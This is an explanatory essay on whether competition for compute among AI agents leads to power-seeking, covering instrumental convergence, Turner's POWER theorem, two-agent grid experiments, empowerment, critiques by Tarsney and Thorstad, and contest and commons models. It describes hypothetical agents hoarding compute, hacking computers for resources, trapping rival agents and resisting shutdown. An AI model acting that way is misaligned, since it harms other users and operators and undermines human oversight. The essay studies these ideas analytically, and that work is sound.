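# Resource competition among AI agents and whether it produces power-seeking

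## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. Most agents now in use are language-model agents, in which a language model runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, that let it act as well as write. All agents need compute, which includes processing time, memory and model access. An agent alone on a machine can use whatever compute the machine has, but when a thousand agents share the same servers and one company budget, each agent's share depends on what the others take.

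Some writers on AI risk expect trouble from this arrangement. They argue that competition for compute, and for the money and access that bring it, would produce agents that gather resources and spread, whatever task people had built them for. Laid out as premises, the argument is short:

1. Agents need compute.
2. Compute is a rivalrous resource: one agent's use leaves less for the others.
3. Agents that hold more compute achieve more, or last longer.
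4. Therefore competition for compute yields agents that acquire resources and expand.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second holds at any given moment, since a processor busy with one job has less time for another, although people can build more processors over a few years. The "or" in the third premise joins two different claims. If more compute helps an agent achieve its task, then an agent able to reason about its situation has a reason to get more. If more compute helps an agent last, then the agents still running next year will tend to be the ones that hold a lot of it, even if none of them reasoned about getting it. The word "yields" in the conclusion is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that existing agents change how they behave, that some agents crowd out others, or that developers end up training agents that habitually acquire resources. These are different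 processes, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

### Power and the seeking of it

Power, in this debate, means the ability to achieve many different goals. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes it as whatever is useful, in a given environment, to many kinds of agents with many kinds of objectives. Examples include money, compute, login credentials, and the trust of someone who can grant those credentials. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts money, energy and compute as power because they make an agent better at pursuing any ends it sets itself, but concedes that "any" involves a fair amount of idealisation. Researchers have also developed a formal measure of power, called POWER.

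Resource acquisition is gaining control of some means, for whatever reason. An office assistant who books a meeting room for Tuesday afternoon at a manager's request is acquiring a resource. Power-seeking is choosing actions because they raise one's own power, beyond what the assigned task permits. The assistant would be seeking power by booking the three best rooms for the whole month, against the office rules, in the belief that spare rooms will be useful whatever the manager wants next. If the manager had told the assistant to hold those rooms all month, the same bookings would only be resource acquisition.

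A booking script set to repeat every week with no end date would keep reserving rooms long after the last meeting. Its behaviour is expansion-oriented because it keeps acquiring resources with no stopping point set by the task, though nobody would say it wants power. Other programs might expand by copying themselves. An agent can also have power without seeking it, as when an assistant's desk happens to be in a private meeting room.

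Carlsmith draws a similar line for machines. In his example, designers intend a system that runs an electrical grid to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only A in certain storms. The people of town B may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to gain or keep anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers for extra processing time to calculate the supply to A, or if it resisted when humans tried to take the grid out of its control. He calls the dangerous case misaligned power-seeking, which by his definition must arise from a problem with the system's objectives. The term is more useful for discussing competition without that condition, because rivals might push an agent with good objectives into the same behaviour.

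### Instrumental convergence

The third premise draws on instrumental convergence, an older thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and surviving. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in a conference volume in February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that AI systems will want space, time, free energy and matter because more of these helps with almost any goal, and that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in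 getting them.

Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. Its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, rewards only winning games. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms, and it would play better with money for chess books and tutors, so it would adopt getting compute and money as sub-goals. Its utility function doesn't penalize theft, so in Omohundro's account it would break into computers and rob banks to get them. It would also resist being unplugged, because it could then no longer play. The harm comes entirely from what its goal leaves out, not from malice or a love of money.

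The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and worded it more carefully. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that across many different final goals and many situations, securing them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. An agent pursues a convergent instrumental goal for its consequences, much as people file tax returns to avoid trouble, which one would not normally call a drive.

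Bostrom's argument for resource acquisition in particular depends on technology. An agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including more computers, backup systems, and defences around whatever it cares about. Further resources would also become easier to acquire, since one self-reproducing space probe, once built and launched, could begin the settlement of a large part of the universe. The agent would then have reason to acquire resources even if it had only a slight use for them. A modest goal would not limit how many resources it could use. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as checking sacrificed nothing that mattered to it and it had nothing better to do.

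### From one agent to several

Neither argument requires a competitor. Bostrom deliberately considers a singleton, a superintelligence that "faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition". He observes that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, to gain status, mates, friends and influence. He aims to show that an agent outside any competitive social world would still accumulate more than a modest amount. The claim about competing agents thus adds rivals to an argument designed to work without them.

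Other agents appear in Omohundro's talk mostly as a source of pressure to be consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and adversaries who notice the pattern can take their money. Competition in markets creates pressure to remove such inconsistencies, and competition between species does something similar in evolution. Real competitors create pressure to fix only the flaws they are currently exploiting, but Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would look for every flaw that anyone might exploit, so his conclusion doesn't depend on there being actual rivals.

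Underneath both arguments lies a simple fact about options, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes out. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁, and let V(π) be the expected value of plan π by the agent's own objective. Then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁,

where "sup" stands for the best value the agent can reach or come arbitrarily close to. More options never make the best available result worse. The inequality has conditions, though. The objective and the agent's model of the world must stay fixed, and every old plan must remain available, at its old value and at no extra cost. Real acquisition takes time, may change the environment and can provoke responses that reduce its worth.

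With several agents, those conditions are hard to meet, and new considerations arise on both sides. Speed starts to matter because, as Omohundro notes, a system that reaches a resource early can use it for longer and gains a first-mover advantage in keeping others away from it. Carlsmith points out that competition also gives an agent an incentive to control whatever would be useful to its opponents, even if the agent has no direct use for it. Resources that others already hold become targets too, although taking them requires a separate skill. In the economic model of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI that makes paperclips starts with no special means of seizing resources or guarding its own. It has to invest in those means, and the investment is worthwhile only against agents weaker than itself, so the AI's decision to invest depends on its power relative to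 theirs.

Competition can also weaken the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom acknowledges that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to pursue more resources, and that an agent that starts late may find everything within its reach already occupied. He adds that strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

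### Four mechanisms

Suppose the logs of a shared computing cluster show that one agent reserves twice as much processing time as it uses. At least four mechanisms could cause this, and what would stop the over-reserving depends on which one is responsible.

Instrumental reasoning is the mechanism that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. The agent has a goal, works out that spare compute would serve it, and reserves some. The goal can simply be a task that a user typed in, provided the agent plans towards it and understands the world well enough to see what more compute would bring. Such an agent should acquire compute only as far as it is useful. It would do so even without rivals, acquire more for harder tasks, and stop once another hour of processing cost more than it added. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, illustrate the limit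 with Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead: a robot with that errand has a use for survival only until it has fetched the coffee. Rivals would matter to such an agent chiefly because they make compute scarcer and more expensive, and a higher price could lead it to reserve less.

Strategic insecurity can lead an agent to reserve more compute than its task requires because it expects other agents to take what it leaves, or to use it against the task. Insecurity here means a forecast of loss, not an emotion. The mechanism requires a model of what rivals can do and are likely to do, as well as a goal. If it is operating, we would expect agents to hoard, grab resources early, and try to keep them from others, but to stop once their own supply is assured. If the cluster's scheduler guaranteed every agent a share that no other agent could touch, an insecure agent would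 no longer have a reason to hoard, while an agent that simply found the extra compute useful would keep asking for it.

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants persist, or leave copies, more than others do. A variant's fitness is its expected rate of persisting and leaving copies. Selection requires no goals or forecasts, but copies must inherit the trait being selected. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of a customer-service agent and every month copies the few that closed the most cases. If the versions that reserve more processing time also close more cases, then within a year most of the fleet will reserve more time than it needs, although no version has changed its behaviour and the staff cared only about cases. Selection predicts this kind of drift in the average across generations of copies. The drift should stop when copying stops, or when reserving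 more time no longer affects which versions the company copies. Computer viruses, which Carlsmith mentions as structures optimised for self-replication that lack agency, can spread widely without having goals. Arguments that natural selection will favour selfish AI agents build on selection of this kind.

Training against rivals shapes a single agent before it is deployed. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. If an agent learns by playing or trading against opponents, and wins more often when it holds more of a scarce resource, training will strengthen the habit of taking that resource. An agent that began with no goal may end up with a habit that works like one. Ngo and colleagues suggest that because so many real tasks require resources, training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They also describe a toy case without opponents,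 in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent still collected many keys, most of which were of no further use for opening boxes. A habit like this would persist after the competition that formed it ended. It should appear even on a cluster with spare capacity, where the explanations based on instrumental reasoning and insecurity both predict restraint, and it should be absent from an otherwise similar agent that never trained under scarcity.

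### Who competes with whom

"Agents compete" can describe different kinds of parties, including copies of one model waiting in the same queue for processors. Carlsmith notes that an agent could have instrumental reasons to promote the survival and resources of others with sufficiently similar objectives, including its own copies. Omohundro expected copies with a shared goal to still favor themselves somewhat, because each can be more certain of its own commitment to that goal than of the others'. In practice, copies of a model often work on unrelated tasks for unrelated people, and their common origin does not determine which of them gets processor time next.

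Agents that serve different users have different goals from the start. They most closely fit the definition in a student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, which reserves "competition" for AI systems that have different goals and only partial power, with none able to destroy or control the others. Identical copies working on one project would not qualify. Agents serving different users may interact only through prices, queues and usage limits. An agent that sees a slow server but no sign of who is slowing it has little basis for predicting what rivals will do, so strategic insecurity is less likely than selection to produce power-seeking here.

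Firms compete too, for chips, customers and investment, but Carlsmith classes corporations with human agents because people run them. A firm can buy a data centre to stay ahead of a rival while every agent inside it keeps to its quota. Under the same pressure, it might loosen the quotas or copy whichever version of its agent earns the most, and rivalry between firms would then drive selection among agents. But agents can compete even without rivalry between firms, since a company with no competitors can have a hundred of its own agents bid against one another for a single budget.

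## How the presence of rivals changes the value of power

Rivals can raise or lower the value of compute to an agent, depending on what the agent would do with it and what the rivals want. Comparing cases requires a numerical measure of power, and most of the formal work uses one from reinforcement learning theory.

### Power as average success

That theory treats an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power without settling on one reward function. Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a given state on average, across the many reward functions it might have:

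POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R is a randomly chosen reward function, and E is the average over those choices. V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, would collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, from almost nothing when γ is near 0 to almost full weight when it is near 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did nothing to reach. The factor in front converts the total into roughly an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

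Suppose every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n such states, POWER is n/(n + 1), so ten options give about 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. Each extra option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

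### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Turner and colleagues then asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions. In a simple example, the left path at a fork leads to a few possible futures, and the right path leads to a copy of those futures plus some more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards between the matching futures on the two sides produces one that makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some that favour right have no partner that favours left.

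"Most" reward functions favour keeping options open in the sense that, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one. Environments often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even if those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

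The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and an agent whose policy is optimal. It also requires the smaller set of futures to match part of the larger one exactly. It counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, although developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

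The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. North-east is still the optimal move with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the higher-POWER state is a detour.

This theory treats other agents only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they had no proof. They wrote that they did not yet understand if, when or why such policies would disempower other agents.

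### Two agents on a grid

Extending POWER to two agents runs into trouble at once. The best policy for each depends on what the other does. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone, but a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, which would leave POWER with several values. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, got around this by having the agents learn one after the other. Their work comes from Gladstone AI, a company that Edouard Harris co-founded. Agent H stands for a human, and agent A for a powerful AI that learns much faster. The procedure runs as follows:

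1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent. The experimenter decides how closely the two are correlated.
2. Train H to collect as much reward as possible while A moves at random, so that H learns to treat A as part of nature.
3. Freeze H's policy, and train A to collect as much reward as possible in H's presence.
4. Put the two trained agents together, and calculate how much reward each would collect from every joint state, meaning every combination of their positions.
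5. Repeat with many pairs of reward functions and take the average.

This gives each agent a POWER figure for each joint state. The formula is Turner's, except that it replaces V* with the value of the agent's trained policy against the other agent's policy. H's policy is no longer optimal, because H learned it before A became competent.

The simplest world was a 3-by-3 grid in which each agent could occupy any of the nine cells, giving 81 joint states. When the two agents had identical reward functions, their POWER was also identical, so the correlation between their goals and the correlation between their POWER were both 1. H gained more from A's freedom of movement than from its own because A was more capable and had the same reward function. H's POWER was 0.9206 when A was in the centre, with the most room to move, and H was in a corner, compared with 0.9139 when their positions were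 reversed.

With independent reward functions, the correlation of goals was 0 and the correlation of POWER fell to about −0.5. H now did best in the centre with A stuck in a corner. States that were better for one agent tended to be worse for the other, although neither was rewarded for the other's failure. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default. To find out how much agreement would remove it, he gave the agents identical rewards some of the time and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation of POWER rose to zero once the correlation of goals reached about 0.2, though that threshold depends heavily on how the rewards are mixed.

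The agents conflict even though they can pass through each other and share a cell on this grid. As Harris notes, each reward belongs to a joint state, so when A moves one cell, H faces a new set of rewards. Each agent in effect has preferences about where the other one stands. If each reward depended only on an agent's own cell, A's position would make no difference to H, and the correlation would be zero. The negative correlation therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals can conflict when they care about the same feature of the world, but not that they conflict whenever they share an environment.

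A later experiment used a maze of 31 cells, again with independent goals, and varied two things: how far ahead the agents planned, and whether they could occupy the same cell. These are the correlations between the two agents' POWER:

| Planning horizon | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents from sharing a cell made cells a rivalrous resource, but it reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Adjacent agents blocked each other's way and both lost POWER, so they had a shared interest in keeping apart, which offset part of their conflict. When A was in the corridor cell beside H, for example, the ban lowered H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

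Far-sighted agents became more opposed under the ban. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an agent standing at the corridor's entrance can trap the other inside. A's POWER was highest in the states where H was in that corridor and A was close enough to seal it. Harris and simonsdsuo report that signs of this appeared fairly abruptly at discount rates somewhere above 0.9. Without the ban, the far-sighted pair was less opposed than the short-sighted one, so planning further ahead did not by itself increase conflict. Conflict grew when far-sighted agents could also obstruct each other at a bottleneck. On a shared cluster, control over the scheduler or login credentials might play the same role as the corridor.

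These results come from a narrow set of experiments. A always learns last, against an opponent that never adapts, and its POWER barely depended on where H stood. The set-up therefore can't represent two similar agents that compete for the same servers and keep adjusting to each other. A also knows H's policy completely, so the model leaves out agents that share a goal but can't be sure that they do. The worlds are tiny, with at most 961 joint states. Harris describes the conclusions as grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation", and adds that the random policy A followed while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly. The experiments also measure how good a state is for each agent, not whether an agent would go out of its way to reach it.

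### Splitting ten units of compute

A simple example can separate the effect of scarcity from the peculiarities of the grid. Suppose two agents split 10 units of compute. One checks contracts and the other designs antennas, so neither cares whether the other succeeds. An agent with c units succeeds with probability c/10, so the two agents' chances of success always add up to 1. Moving one unit from one agent to the other lowers the first agent's chance by 0.1 and raises the second's by the same amount. Across the possible splits, their chances of success have a correlation of −1, even though their goals are unrelated.

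Now suppose that each task needs 4 units and that any more would be useless. Both agents succeed if the units are split 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4. An agent with 4 units has no reason to keep a fifth from the other agent. The compute is as rivalrous as before, but the agents no longer have a conflict over it. If each task needed 6 units, the conflict would return in a harsher form, because the agents would need 12 units and have only 10, so one would have to fail.

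Other tasks fall between these extremes: more compute always helps, but each extra unit helps less. Suppose an agent with c units of compute succeeds with probability c/(c + 1), the same curve as POWER with c options. If two agents have 5 units each, each succeeds with probability 0.83. An agent that raised its share to 9 units would increase its own probability to 0.90 and cut the other's to 0.50. Its gain is only about 0.07, which even a modest penalty or a small risk of retaliation would outweigh.

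The c/10 case also describes an agent that doesn't yet know its next task. If the task is equally likely to need any whole number of units from 1 to 10, the probability that c units will be enough is c/10. Because POWER averages over every task the agents might have had, two agents that each turn out to need only 4 units can be in complete conflict over POWER while having no conflict over their actual tasks. An agent with one well-defined job resembles the 4-unit case, while a general-purpose assistant that expects a stream of unknown requests is closer to the c/10 case and has more reason to want spare capacity.

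### When one agent's gain is another's loss

With success at c/10, the agents are playing a constant-sum game, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one can gain only if another loses. Jacob Stavrianos, in a research project that Turner mentored, defined a player's power in such a game as the best reward it could expect by changing only its own actions while the other players' strategies stay fixed, averaged over the goals it might have. He proved that the players' powers add up to at least the constant total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium.

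The proof is short. The rewards that players currently expect add up to the constant, which we can call C. Each player's power is at least what it currently expects, since carrying on as before is one of its choices. Hence

sum of all players' power ≥ sum of their expected rewards = C,

and the two sides are equal only if no player could do better by changing its actions, which is what a Nash equilibrium means. In a chess game between two beginners, perfect play by either would win, so both have the power to win although only one of them can. As the players improve, they make fewer mistakes for each other to exploit, and total power shrinks towards the constant.

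Stavrianos drew from this a principle of "power-scarcity", that in games with several agents, gaining power tends to come at someone else's expense, and more so as the agents get smarter. The proof covers only the constant-sum case, where one player's gain is always another's loss. When each agent needs just 4 of the 10 units, the probabilities of success can add up to 2, and better play by one agent takes nothing from the other. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical rewards would have as much power in total as if each got its best case. Competing AI agents would usually fall between these two cases, and greater skill makes power scarce only to the extent that their game is close to constant-sum.

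### Control without any reward

An older measure, empowerment, does not use reward functions. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses, which is the most information its actions could convey to its own future sensors. In a predictable world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In one 10-by-10 maze, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits at the worst position, where the agent could reach about 11 cells, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it could reach about 46.

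A box in the middle of an open grid can lower or raise an agent's empowerment. An immovable box lowered empowerment in the cells around it because it blocked the agent's path. A box that the agent could both push and see raised empowerment nearby because the agent could bring about more distinct outcomes. Another agent might have either effect. It adds to what its neighbours can achieve if it responds to their requests, but limits them if it only occupies a bottleneck.

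Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to several agents sharing an environment. Under this definition, one agent can reduce another's power without taking any resource from it. Suppose two agents each have a switch, the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, and each agent can sense only the lamp. If one agent leaves its switch alone, the other controls the lamp completely and has one bit of empowerment. If one agent flips its switch at random, the other's choices make no detectable difference, and its empowerment drops to zero. If they took turns, each could control the lamp half the time. On a shared server, an agent whose jobs finish late at random because of other agents' traffic is in a similar position. It could benefit from a guaranteed time slot even if it got no more compute overall.

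Both measures depend on how the modeller describes the world. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent can sense every action it has ever taken, every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, and empowerment becomes equal everywhere. The agent is then counted as having many more options, though it has no more control over anything that matters to it. Counting the states of a decision process can mislead in the same way.

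### When power is rivalrous, and when it predicts behaviour

Power need not be rivalrous even when compute is. The philosopher Christian Tarsney illustrates this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them proposed other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous once they want different toppings and won't give way, because one person can then get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Under those conditions, an agent that seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the precise conditions open.

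He mainly asks how much an observer could predict about an agent without knowing anything about its final goals. He models power as the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to reach it. Having more compute is close to this second case if it improves the agent's chances of achieving any goal it might have.

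Few real choices are so clear-cut, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the first option, which guarantees success, than with the second, which succeeds with probability 11/12. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome does better with the second option, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. The power to prevent an outcome is therefore different from the power to make one more likely, and which an agent prefers depends on its goals.

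Competition between agents involves many trade-offs. An agent that takes half of a rival's quota gains processing time, but it may lose the rival's cooperation or have its account suspended. Taking the quota makes some futures possible and rules out others, so nobody can tell from instrumental convergence alone whether the agent would do it.

The thesis is more predictive for an agent that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve almost any goal better than almost any alternative. In a world of many agents where none can hope for this, and where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other good things, Tarsney expects convergence to reveal "relatively little about the likely behavior" of the agents. This is a problem for the argument from competition, because a thousand evenly matched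 agents sharing a cluster are closer to the second situation, where the general theory predicts least. If one agent pulled far ahead of the rest, the theory would become more informative about that agent.

### From useful to pursued

An agent may not seek power even when power would clearly help it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" holds that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have many goals and don't sacrifice all the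 others to one. He argues that supporting fears of human extinction or permanent disempowerment requires a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner's theorem for that purpose. First, the theorem is mostly about avoiding shutdown, and the step from there to seizing resources at others' expense is a conjecture. Second, the threat might be easy to remove by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Replying that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same means giving up the count of states that the original conclusion about shutdown relied on. Third, agents act on the values they have. An agent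 that values shutdown above everything else will shut down, even if most shuffles of its values would have led it to stay on.

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, argues that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. In a passage Tarsney quotes, he says that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without cost, then it is useful by definition, and calling it useful is uninformative. He also argues, as Thorstad reports, that an agent inclined to keep its options open might be unwise to disempower humans, since having fewer agents to interact with would close off options. The same holds among AI agents. An agent that drove the others off a cluster would gain their compute but could no longer buy from them or delegate to them.

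One reply is that Thorstad is arguing against predictions of catastrophe, and competition for compute could cause much less serious problems. He accepts that most people sometimes pursue money, and an agent that pursued spare processing time to the same moderate degree could still over-reserve a cluster. Tarsney adds that concern doesn't require certainty, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He also considers agents with a direct aversion to seeking power. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's values should think an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion, so the overall tendency is still towards seeking power.

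That last reply depends on the observer's ignorance of the agent's values, but developers know something about those values because they train agents on human writing and reward some kinds of conduct over others. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools and a real deadline, but it is some evidence against treating the agent's values as a random draw.

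Another reply locates the danger in plans rather than values. It argues that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that work involve gathering resources and removing obstacles. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* answers that the danger depends on how an AI system makes decisions, since a system that searches among plans people would approve of is not picking at random from all plans that work. Turner's own view of rewards has moved in a similar direction. A note now at the top of the post by Stavrianos, on Turner's website, warns against treating reward functions as goals, because rewards shape what develops inside a system during training but don't give it an objective to maximise.

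If that is right, the average over reward functions measures how useful a position would be to agents in general, but it is weak evidence of what a particular trained agent will try to get. A contract-checking agent that needs 4 units might stop at 4, or it might keep reserving more because larger reservations led to higher reward during training, and POWER would be the same in both cases.

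## Arms races, pre-emption and the case for bargaining

Strategic insecurity can lead an agent that needs 4 units of compute to reserve 6. If every agent does this, they can all end up holding or spending more than their tasks require, even though none values power for its own sake. Economists and political scientists have long studied such races among firms, lobbyists and states. They have also studied why rivals so often settle, and much of that work applies to AI agents.

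### Spending to win

Suppose several agents want the same block of compute, worth V to each of them, and each can improve its chances by spending on bids, repeated requests or a polished case for priority. In a model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of everything the contestants spend. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, works through the model and its many descendants. An agent that spends x while the others spend y between them can expect

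V × x/(x + y) − x.

Everyone pays, including the losers. Spending one more unit raises the expected winnings by V × y/(x + y)², and the agent should stop when that gain has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. If all n agents are alike, then y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

| Agents | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
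| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 0.04V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 0.01V |

Two agents competing for compute together spend half its value on the contest, and ten spend 90%. If the ten drew lots instead, each could expect a tenth of that value without spending anything, ten times what the contest leaves each of them. Each agent spends less as rivals join, so a monitor that watched only one agent would see its spending fall while the group's total rose to nearly the full value of the compute.

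Escalation also has a limit in this model. With V set to 1, an agent's best reply to a single rival who spends y is √y − y. The agent should spend 0.21 if the rival spends 0.09, and 0.25 if the rival spends 0.25. Beyond that point it should spend less as the rival spends more, and only 0.09 if the rival spends 0.81. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that contestants do not spend more than the prize is worth in any Nash equilibrium, even when winning depends very steeply on spending. Some early theorists had suspected that they might in such contests.

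Some agents would not enter the race. If three agents compete and one needs twice the resources of the others for the same effort, Corchón's formulas imply that its best choice is to make no effort. Agents with other work to do will also stay out once the contest becomes crowded. If the prize is worth 100 and an agent could earn 4 elsewhere, agents will enter only until there are five, when each can expect 100/25 = 4 from competing. The effort is wasted only if it is useless to everyone else, so agents that competed for processor time by running their jobs more efficiently would benefit their operator.

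### Using up a commons

Competition in a commons, a shared resource that its users can damage or exhaust, harms the resource itself, whereas a Tullock contest leaves the prize intact. Suppose ten agents share a database server, and any of them can send a burst of speculative queries in case the answers prove useful. A burst raises the sender's payoff by 3, but it slows the server, which lowers the payoff of all ten agents by 1 each. An agent therefore gains 2 on balance by sending a burst, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten send one, each gains 3 and loses 10. This problem is called the tragedy of the commons, a name the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968.

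*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a more familiar example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. People could always have done this, but the effort of phoning every restaurant deterred most of them, and the assistant removes that effort. It can cause this problem without hostile intent or any information about other diners. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) predicts that agents will reproduce the problems that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in unmanaged commons, at a speed and scale that strain the usual institutions.

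Processor time recovers from overuse faster than fish or pasture. An overfished lake may take years to recover, but an overloaded server recovers when the queue clears. The harm lasts longer when agents exhaust a shared monthly budget, or when they send a website so much traffic that it blocks all automated visitors, so the comparison with a fishery works best for those resources.

### Defence that looks like a threat

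The agents in the contest and the commons want more of something, but an arms race can also begin among agents that are content with what they have. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how a state's efforts to protect itself often make other states less safe, which leads them to arm as well. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies.

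Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line there, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and both countries would have spent a great deal of money. The memorandum recommended building and, as Jervis points out, left out the possibility that neither side would build.

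An agent that keeps a standby copy on a second machine, in case the first fails, is in a similar position to Britain. The standby makes its work safer but also doubles its capacity to outbid or crowd out others, and an observer cannot tell from the reservation which use the agent intends. Other agents might respond with standby copies of their own until the cluster is full of idle machines.

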